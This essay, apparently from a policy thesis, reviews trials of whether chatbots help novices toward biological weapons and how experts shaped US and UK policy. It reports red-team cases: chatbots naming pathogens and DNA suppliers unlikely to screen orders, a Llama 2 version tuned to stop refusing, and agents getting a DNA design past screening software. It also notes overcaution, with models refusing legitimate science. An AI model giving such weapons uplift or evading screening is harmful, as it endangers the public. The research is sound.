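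## How the experts responded to experiments that found little or no effect

Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments on whether chatbots help people with the work of making a biological weapon, and some of the most careful ones found little or no effect. Under Haas's withdrawal criterion, members of an epistemic community should change their advice when results like these undermine the beliefs behind it. An expert can also lower an estimate of the danger without changing the policy recommendation, so it helps to track the two separately.

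### Demonstrations without a control group

In 2023, students with no scientific training on an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future tested whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and gave advice on making them, including which DNA suppliers were unlikely to screen orders. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* concludes that once someone credibly identifies a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, language models will put it within reach of many people, including some who have hardly worked in a laboratory or never have.

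Kevin Esvelt, who worked on that study, also took part in a second one later that year. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which participants sought help with obtaining and releasing the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. They put openly malicious questions to the standard version of Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and alter, and to a version tuned to stop it refusing. Gopal and colleagues concluded that if developers let anyone download and alter more capable models, people will be able to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards are.

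Neither study compared the chatbots' users with people who had only the internet. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn raised this kind of objection in *Propaganda or Science*, which checks the sources behind a policy paper that, by 1a3orn's description, called for banning powerful open-source models. The best evidence 1a3orn found was statements from Anthropic, based on data that outsiders couldn't see. The rest of the evidence traced back to a single experiment with no control group.

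The criticism is correct about uplift, because a demonstration of what a chatbot will write doesn't show how much it adds to what people can already find on the internet. In an online discussion, the hackathon's organisers agreed that their paper hadn't shown that existing open models made bioterrorism by non-experts much more likely, but they stood by their claim about future models.

Some specialists had been more careful from the start. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) calls it an open question whether the language models of the time taught dangerous subjects better than a search engine did. It argues only that those models or future systems could, because they combine many sources, adapt explanations to beginners and mention things a user hadn't thought to ask about.

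### Two written trials

RAND was also cautious at first. Its preliminary report found that AI could generate concerning text but left the practical effect to later research, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) then studied that effect in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They compared teams playing attackers who were planning a large-scale biological attack. Some teams had a chatbot and the internet, while others had only the internet. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

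RAND reported that the existing generation of language models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. According to DailyAI, the teams with a chatbot produced slightly less viable plans than the others, and no team produced a workable one. But the chatbots still had their safeguards, and refusals hindered some participants, so the study couldn't show how much an unprotected model would have helped. Mouton said the result "doesn't preclude the possibility" of future models closing the gap in attackers' knowledge.

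A few days later, OpenAI published its own trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biology experts and fifty students answered questions about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those with only the internet. The gain among students was 0.25 points. OpenAI described these gains as "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

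Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that even that wording may overstate the result, because the participants looked up information and didn't create anything. Other critics objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant. Researchers often apply such a correction when they make many comparisons, since one may look significant by chance. But the correction also makes a real effect easier to miss, and a company testing its own product has some interest in not finding one.

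OpenAI planned further tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, another US nuclear weapons laboratory, which said in its announcement that the earlier experiments had covered only written tasks. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level in its safety rules, according to Fortune (2025). Nobody had yet published a large trial in a laboratory, so the warning was based on what the models could do by themselves.

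### Results that pointed the other way

By 2025 the models could answer difficult virology questions by themselves. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, Luca Righetti recalls that o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Later models did better still on the Virology Capabilities Test, scoring 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28 per cent, which was above the experts' average of 22 per cent but about half what the models scored alone. The novices failed to use much of the models' knowledge even on a written test, where a lack of laboratory skill couldn't have held them back.

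In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. That same month, two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with a difficult stage of producing poliovirus. RAND staff had therefore published evidence on both sides within two years. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based tasks, including getting a DNA design past screening software. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three.

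One of the clearest positive results with human participants came from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks.

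OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Richard Moulange pointed out on 80,000 Hours that the companies always put it this way and never had definitive evidence that the models did help. A small trial that finds no effect can seldom rule out a moderate one, so a company that acts because it can't rule out a risk may keep its safeguards after almost any null result.

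Moulange thinks people with more training are the greater worry. He and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued in 2024 that AI would help people of middling ability most, because a complete beginner is likely to fail even with good advice and the most capable groups can already succeed without it. The experts in OpenAI's trial gained more than the students, which fits this argument. Moulange also cites Anthropic's tests on people with doctoral-level training. Those who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 did no better than the comparison group, but those who used Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of the year did much better. Their score was close to the level Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign.

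He admits these samples were small. The tests also measured written work, and a good written plan can still fail. *Bio hazards* reports that Anthropic later asked biology experts to plan a catastrophic attack with its Mythos model. Evaluators found flaws in even the best plans, and one evaluator said Mythos had suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure".

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest test so far of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them worked with only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google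 DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, which avoided the refusals that had been a problem in RAND's study.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists its funders as Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers. Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

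The main measure, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

AI helped less than most of the experts and superforecasters had predicted. The table compares the result with the figures the team used to plan the trial and with the forecasts Parry and colleagues collected before anyone outside the team knew the outcome.

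| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these numbers would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The 95 per cent confidence interval puts the AI group's success rate between roughly a quarter of the internet group's rate and 2.62 times that rate. If the internet group's 6.6 per cent is treated as exact, the upper limit for the AI group is about 17 per cent. The result is therefore strong evidence against the 27 per cent that the median forecaster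 expected, and even stronger evidence against the planning assumption, but it is compatible with a moderate benefit.

Hong and colleagues looked for such a benefit by combining results from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main measure because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 stages monitored. These results are not all separate pieces of evidence, because many of the stages follow one another, and a group that gets ahead at one will tend to stay ahead at the next.

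The participants who used AI and those who did not both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to find the models less helpful, while the others became more confident that AI would have helped them.

A real attacker would face some difficulties that the participants didn't, because the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, practise more with the models, or use software that makes them easier to work with. Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

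### Changes in estimates

Righetti reports for METR that the result led several people to revise their estimates of the risk "somewhat downwards". Parry and colleagues questioned 65 of their 77 forecasters again. After learning the result, 26 had lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 had not changed it and nine had raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

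There are good reasons for this modest response to a large surprise. The forecasters were estimating the risk from novices with chatbots, but also from accidents and skilled attackers, about which the trial gave no direct information. Among the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial best, eight kept their estimates, six lowered them and one raised them.

SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' exchanges with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Joe Torres, one of the trial's organisers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The analysts inferred that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. If so, the trial is less reassuring about future models, because developers can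 reduce a model's errors much more easily than they can teach someone hands-on skills.

Abi Olvera, in contrast, takes the trial as support for her view that the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, she notes that fewer than 8 per cent of participants completed even the basic tasks and that building a weapon takes many more steps. If each of seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, for example, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1 per cent.

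Olvera's arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50 to 70 per cent. The overall chance would rise from about 0.8 to about 8 per cent, more than ten times as high. Olvera would answer that AI helps substantially with only some of the steps, and the trial gives her some support, since a small advantage at most stages didn't lead to more people finishing. But her argument shows that attacks by novices are unlikely, and doesn't rule out AI making them much more likely.

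### Changes in recommendations

No member of the network appears to have withdrawn a policy recommendation because of the trial. Whether this fails Haas's test depends on what each recommendation was based on. The recommendation to screen DNA orders never depended on the claim that chatbots help novices. The companies' safeguards do depend on it, because many of the thresholds that trigger them refer specifically to helping a novice make a known biological weapon.

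Righetti still wants those safeguards. He argues that developers need months to build them and that a proper trial takes about as long, so a company that waits for proof of danger will be late. But he distinguishes when a company should start developing safeguards from when it needs them to work reliably, which others tend to confuse. A null result could reasonably delay the second without affecting the first. He also limits his argument about waiting between trials to models whose safeguards a company can still tighten after release, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

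His work has since moved towards a different danger. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can do some biological design work on their own, which would let more people use specialised tools and let experts test far more designs. New evidence supported this shift, including the agents' performance in ABC-Bench, although an interest group might also change its focus after a disappointing result. Alex Kleinman helped produce both the alarming ABC-Bench result and the null result of the laboratory trial, which he led with Hong and Alyssa Mathiowetz.

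Moulange has an even better answer to the charge of changing the subject. In 2024, about two years before the trial's results came out, his group said that novices would probably gain little and that more capable people would gain more. The trial agreed with the prediction about novices. The prediction about more capable people still needs a good test, because the evidence on trained people comes mostly from small written exercises.

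Other members kept using the older kind of evidence. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) recounts how, in April 2026, two months after the trial appeared, Esvelt and the Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the *New York Times* that chatbots had given them alarming answers. Relman said that one had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The companies replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. Much the same argument had followed the MIT exercise in 2023, and it had the same gap, since an expert's conversation with a chatbot doesn't show what a novice could do with it. Such a conversation can show that a company's safeguards aren't working, and Relman got one company to add some, although he thought them insufficient.

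In *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia called the laboratory trial and the Scale AI study the most rigorous attempts yet to measure the risk. But a month later, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, he warned that the risk of bioterrorism was rising and cited a robotic laboratory in which GPT-5 had run 36,000 experiments. The experiments cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. This is evidence that AI can direct laboratory work, but few would-be attackers have a robotic laboratory.

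### Publishing unwelcome results

The strongest evidence for the epistemic community account is that members of the expert network helped produce the null results. RAND ran and published its own study. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for biosecurity measures, helped pay for a trial that weakened one of the best-known arguments for concern, and its representative sat on the board that approved publication. SecureBio, whose written test had done much to create that concern, then helped analyse why the models had been of so little use.

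A suspicious reader could reply that the funders expected a different result. The planning figures support this, because the team designed the trial to detect a success rate that more than doubled. But it takes more courage to publish a null result, and to put it in the abstract before the more encouraging analyses as Hong and colleagues did, than to fund a trial that one expects to find an effect. An interest group could have done the same to protect its reputation, but it would have been less likely to.

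There is little evidence on newer models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The AI company Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Assessors checked the written plans for 14 features that a successful plan should have. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices, but acknowledges a small sample and one extreme result.

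That conclusion goes further than the design allows. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but measuring uplift requires a control group that uses neither. The company, which wanted to release a model, drew its reassuring conclusion without such a group, as Esvelt and his colleagues had done in 2023 when they reached an alarming one. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

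### Whether a claim about the next model can fail

The network's members said at the time that many of their claims were about the future. The hackathon paper was about future models, and Mouton repeated the point when he announced that existing models had made no measurable difference. Models then improved quickly. A trial of mid-2025 models can't refute a prediction about later ones, and a trial that nine people finished is too small to rule out a moderate effect, even for the models it tested.

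This defence can be made whatever an experiment finds, because there will always be a next model, and testing the present one cannot refute a warning about it. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, said in the Hindustan Times that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance, but that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now". This may be good advice, but no experiment could count against it.

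Some of the earlier predictions can now be checked, however. The models that Active Site tested were among the future models that people were warning about in 2023. They were far more capable than Llama 2, they had no safety classifiers, and the researchers supplied everything a participant needed. Even so, 73 of the 77 people who used them didn't complete three simplified tasks in eight weeks. This is substantial evidence against the MIT study's claim that language models would put pandemic agents within reach of people with little or no training, at least on the timescale its readers might have expected. The study gave no date, so its defenders can say that the time hasn't come yet.

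Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. The forecasters also said in advance how they would respond to a strong result. If 25 per cent succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak would rise to 0.7 per cent. These dated, numerical forecasts make it easier to check whether the forecasters raise their risk estimates if later trials find a large effect, and lower them if the success rate stays at 5 per cent.

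The trial cost 1.9 million dollars, less than one of the leading written benchmarks, so repeating it is affordable. Righetti proposes running one every six months. He also wants companies to decide beforehand which results would trigger stronger safeguards. He gives the example of a 15-percentage-point improvement, which would have clearer implications now that the first trial has set a baseline.

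The network's members have said much less about which results would justify relaxing a safeguard. Safeguards have drawbacks, as Righetti acknowledges when he mentions models that refuse legitimate scientific questions. A developer could promise, for instance, to loosen its restrictions on ordinary laboratory advice if two trials, each large enough to detect a doubling in novices' success, found no such effect. By supporting such a promise, experts would give their critics a fair chance to prove them wrong.

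## How expert advice entered government and whether it lasted

The network's advice reached federal policy before most of the experiments on novices took place. When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the public evidence that chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic consisted mainly of demonstrations without a control group. The order still used the idea of novice uplift to define a dangerous model. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its first example of such a task is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

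### RAND's part in the order

RAND helped with the order, but accounts differ on how much. Senator Ted Cruz described both accounts in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported in December 2023 that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and some of his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. It reported that they had worked especially on section 4, which covers safety and security and includes most of the order's provisions on biology.

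Sella Nevo, who then directed RAND's biosecurity centre, responded to Politico's article in an interview with VentureBeat that month. He found it conspiratorial and said RAND had advised policymakers for decades: "It is literally what we do." He also said that his centre had neither known about the order nor been directly involved in it, though its work might have influenced some of the non-security parts. Nevo was speaking for one small centre, so his denial doesn't contradict what Politico reported about Alstott. But if he is right, the RAND researchers who worked on DNA screening were not the ones who helped draft the order.

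Matheny and Alstott could get a hearing without a fellowship because both had worked in the Biden White House, at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, before they joined RAND in 2022. They were in effect advising their old offices, which is common in Washington and makes it hard to separate the influence of RAND's research from that of personal ties.

Alstott had also tried to persuade Congress. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in autumn 2023, describes an email he sent that April with a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked for this because the plan wasn't final. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also wanted licensing,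 while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it looked like "picking winners".

Biden's order contains no licensing scheme, although a well-connected expert and the head of a leading company both supported one. This suggests that neither could dictate the text. The evidence isn't strong, because a president can use only powers that Congress has already granted, and a licensing scheme would probably have needed a new law.

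### Comparing the testimony with the order

Cruz was the senior Republican on the committee when he wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, less than two months before a presidential election. His letter is a partisan attack. He presents the order as a plan to control Americans' speech, describes the safety standards it called for as "woke", and calls Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, the charitable arm of AI companies. But he also makes a checkable claim, that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a senior RAND official had given Congress the year before.

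The official was Alstott, and the recommendations come from his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). The table compares the recommendations with the order Biden signed 41 days later.

| Alstott's recommendation | Biology? | What the order did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for huge training runs | No | Required reports on clusters, and told officials to propose reporting and identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Set no security standard for clusters |
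| 2. Make developers of the most powerful models protect them from theft and leaks | No | Required developers to report their protections, but set no minimum |
| 3. Require independent safety assessments, with unsafe models held back | Partly | Required developers to report the results of safety tests, including tests related to biological weapons. Gave nobody the power to hold a model back |
| 4. Create a safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety problems | No | Created no general scheme |
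| 5. Require customer checks by gene synthesis services and makers of synthesis machines | Yes | Ordered a screening framework that included customer checks, and made federal research money depend on it |
| 6. Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | Yes | Included sequence screening in the same framework, but set no length |

Cruz's claim is therefore exaggerated. Five of Alstott's six recommendations have counterparts in the order, all weaker than what Alstott asked for. The sixth, the safe harbour, is missing. The order provides for sharing information about AI-related theft of intellectual property and about clinical errors in health care, but neither is a general arrangement for AI developers to report safety problems.

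The most precise match is a computing threshold unrelated to biology. Alstott suggested applying his security rule to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the order uses the same number as its interim threshold for reporting. A shared number is better evidence of a common source than a shared topic is, but it doesn't show that the source was Alstott. Nevo told VentureBeat that the provisions on protecting models came from voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House months earlier.

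The order's provision on DNA screening is closer to an older proposal than to Alstott's. Alstott wanted a direct requirement to screen, whoever the buyer was. The order instead directed agencies that fund life sciences research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed the framework. The federal advisory board on biosecurity had recommended that arrangement in December 2006. Alstott may have helped to put screening on the White House's agenda in 2023, but the older group of biosecurity specialists had already supplied the policy. The drafters may also have chosen it because they could attach conditions to grants without new legislation.

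For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set the reporting threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure, which brought some biological design tools under the reporting duty. This important provision has no counterpart in the testimony, where Alstott's list covered only powerful AI in general and DNA synthesis. Whoever proposed the lower threshold had a more specific influence on AI biosecurity policy than any shown in the table.

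### What officials heard and what they asked for

Alstott told the senators that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". Early the next year, his organisation, RAND, published its trial with teams of mock attackers, which found no measurable change in the risk. The testimony and the finding are compatible if "assisting" includes help that an attacker could also have found on the internet, but a senator is unlikely to have understood it that way. RAND notes on the written testimony that it is not a research publication and that the opinions are Alstott's own.

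The testimony affected at least one listener. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to Politico. His wording suggests he was already worried. Senators also used the network's written work. An April 2024 letter on Senator Jack Reed's Senate website (U.S. Senate, 2024) cited findings from RAND and Gryphon Scientific on AI and biology, along with an assessment by the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office and research at Carnegie Mellon University.

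Biden's order also gave Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The department was to consult AI companies, academics and "third-party model evaluators" as appropriate. The evaluator category fits groups such as SecureBio, so the order gave part of the network an official role. The order also gave the Defense Department 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies, which published its report on AI in the life sciences in 2025. The study was also to cover the security of biological data. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, explains that the federal government owns or helps fund many of the largest biological databases.

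The screening framework was also due within 180 days, and the White House issued it in April 2024, before the Academies could report. Not waiting was reasonable for DNA screening, because the case for it didn't depend on AI. But when officials also set reporting duties for AI models, they accepted the network's account of the danger, at least provisionally, before anyone had tested it properly.

### Fellowships, secondments and boards

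Outside groups can help decide who the officials are, as well as send them drafts. The Horizon Institute's fellowships place people with technical training in government and think tanks. In autumn 2023, Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through Horizon, working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Others worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The Senate Commerce Committee, from which Cruz later sent his letter, had hosted a fellow and then hired that person full-time.

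There is much less evidence about biosecurity. Politico identified one biosecurity fellow, in Senator Todd Young's office. Young's spokesperson said the fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and spent more time on the senator's work for a national commission on biotechnology. The article doesn't connect any fellow to the biological parts of Biden's order.

How fellows are selected matters more than where any one of them is placed. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon may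 well have picked fellows with varied opinions, but people who already worry about catastrophes are more likely to apply to a programme that advertises an interest in them, which would tilt the pool even if nobody asked about beliefs.

Experts also enter government on secondment. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits, who usually stay on their home employer's payroll. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one case from government records. While at the White House, Matheny used the act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, a colleague from CSET, the Georgetown think tank Matheny had founded. (This is not the Buchanan who co-wrote the Livermore summary.) Benjamin Buchanan then helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

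That case shows how a well-placed official can recruit from his former institution, but the policy concerned chips, so the case isn't evidence about biological weapons. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner itself accepts that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that Buchanan's ties to CSET don't mean its donors dictated his views.

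In another letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz complained that such arrangements let agencies obtain talent "at no cost while avoiding oversight and transparency". The government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan's salary and benefits every month, so the complaint about cost doesn't apply to him. It applies better to fellows paid by a foundation. Transparency is a fair concern in both cases. The *Examiner* got its documents through a freedom of information request, more than three years after Matheny left the White House.

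Advisory boards are usually more transparent, because the government announces who is on them. In testimony on synthetic biology and AI, published by RAND, Matheny told the House Intelligence Committee that he had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as an appointee of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Biden's order created another board of AI experts from companies, universities and government to advise Homeland Security on critical infrastructure. It also set up a task force to speed up the hiring of AI specialists, partly through fellowship programmes. The network had helped to write the order, which made it easier for people like its members to enter government.

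Defenders of these routes usually say that Washington had too few people who understood the technology. Politico found that both supporters and critics of the network gave this shortage as a main reason for its growth. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

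The shortage of specialist staff is a good reason for an office to accept a fellow, but it also increases the fellow's influence. A senator whose only specialist is a fellow can't easily tell which of that person's views other specialists would dispute. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. In a small field, that rule would exclude many of the people who know the subject. Disclosing who pays each fellow would be easier to achieve, and David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for that.

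### After the change of power

Donald Trump withdrew Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, which ended its reporting duties for large models and computing clusters and removed its definition that mentioned help for non-experts. On 23 January he also signed Executive Order 14179, which directed senior officials to end all the measures the Biden administration had adopted to regulate advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. If the network's influence had depended entirely on friends in the Biden White House, its other policies should have ended too.

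DNA screening survived under Trump. He could have abolished the 2024 screening framework, but his May 2025 order on biological research told agencies to revise or replace it. His AI Action Plan endorsed screening two months later, although the administration then saw AI mainly as a race with China and favoured leaving developers alone.

NSTM-6, which replaced the framework in November 2026, is stricter than Biden's 2023 order. The order directed officials to "encourage" suppliers to screen, and suggested that suppliers could attest that they followed the framework. NSTM-6 replaced attestation with certification and penalties. Its threshold of 50 nucleotides is the length Alstott had suggested, though the match alone doesn't prove that officials got it from him. NIST's role dates from the 2023 order, which directed the agency to start working with industry on screening specifications and ways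 to check that suppliers met them.

By late 2026, however, much of this had not been put into practice. The policy would not take full effect for almost a year, and NIST's funding was in doubt. The government had also dismantled some of the offices that might have helped. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants at Livermore in March 2026 described a "stand down" of national biosecurity institutions, including the White House's central coordinating function. Many experts there thought the United States was more vulnerable to biological threats than ever before. The summary describes this as part of a boom-and-bust cycle of White House interest in biosecurity that has lasted nearly 30 years and six administrations.

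These events fit badly with Haas and Adler's view that experts' influence lasts mainly through the institutions they help to build, since the government closed or weakened several institutions but tightened the rule. Haas could point to NIST, which kept its role throughout. The loss of staff elsewhere may also help explain why the new policy came 15 months late. But posts in government can't be the main reason screening survived, because so many of the people who held them had gone.

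### What became of model testing

Testing of AI models followed a different course. Trump's officials showed little interest in new controls at first, then became more cautious in 2026. In May, Trump was considering an executive order on AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, played a key role in lobbying him not to sign it. Kahn adds that much of Trump's own political movement favoured regulation.

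Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about two weeks later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the order continues a largely voluntary approach to evaluating AI systems and focuses on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The report also describes a shift since Biden's order from AI "safety" to AI "security". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers the order largely an extension of existing industry practice to more federal agencies.

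The voluntary tests may still cover biological dangers, but developers no longer have to report the results, as they did under Biden's order. That requirement reflected the network's fear about novices more directly than any other rule. Experts who want compulsory testing have had to start again with an administration whose main worry about AI models in 2026 was hacking.

The 2026 order offers a useful comparison for judging RAND's role. In Lawfare, two commentators describe its section on vetting models as "conspicuously hands-off" and note that it resembles a proposal one of them had made with Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House. A recent official had again published a plan, and his former employer had again adopted something like it, although the White House wanted to hear from different former officials in 2026 than in 2023. The resemblance alone does not show that Ball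 had captured the administration, and the same caution should apply to Alstott.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain also changed government, so it provides a partial check. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and issued the voluntary screening guidance three months later. It also kept the Conservatives' AI Safety Institute, renamed it the AI Security Institute and later added the AI Biosecurity Lab. Both main British parties therefore backed this work, as both main American parties backed DNA screening.

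Access doesn't seem to have produced stricter rules. Politico claimed in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. If that was roughly true, the newer part of the network had at least as much access in London as in Washington. Yet Britain gave suppliers voluntary guidance, while American grantees will face penalties.

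The European Commission has proposed the broadest rules, because its biotechnology act would also cover sales to private customers. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so it is too early to call it lasting policy. The Commission's preference for common rules across the single market may explain the proposal just as well as advice from biosecurity experts. Network members also work across borders, and IBBIS is based in Geneva, so none of these three governments can serve as a case in which the experts were absent.

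### Why screening outlasted the order

The survival of DNA screening could mean that the experts persuaded officials of both parties. The Trump administration disliked its predecessor's AI policy, spent 18 months replacing the screening framework, and ended up with a stricter one. Writing a stricter rule, rather than just leaving the old one in place, is what one would expect if officials looked at the problem again and found the case convincing.

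Officials may have been persuaded for reasons that had little to do with AI. Biden's order justified screening partly by the claim that AI could substantially increase the misuse of synthetic DNA. Trump moved the policy into an order about biological research, and his administration went on to restrict "dangerous gain-of-function" experiments. The Action Plan connected screening with AI again, but the policies that depended most on novice uplift were the ones that Trump dropped. This suggests that officials accepted the older specialists' advice on DNA more firmly than the newer specialists' warnings about language models.

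Another possibility is that national security arguments appeal to any government. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, calls for "complete AI dominance". Yet it also welcomes letting national security officials test the most powerful models, as long as the tests are voluntary (Mahmood, 2026, *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*). The change from "safety" to "security" helps experts offer similar measures to governments with very different values. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because Biden's officials had also defended the reports on training runs and computing clusters as security measures, and those reports didn't last.

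Company support explains more of the difference. The DNA measure lasted, and some DNA suppliers wanted a binding rule for commercial reasons. The duties on AI models, which lapsed, fell on much larger companies and had powerful opponents. Zuckerberg's lobbying in 2026 shows that at least one of these companies' leaders was willing to oppose a new order in person. For the model-testing rules, this looks more like corrosive capture than like experts using regulation to protect leading firms, although the lobbying alone doesn't prove it.

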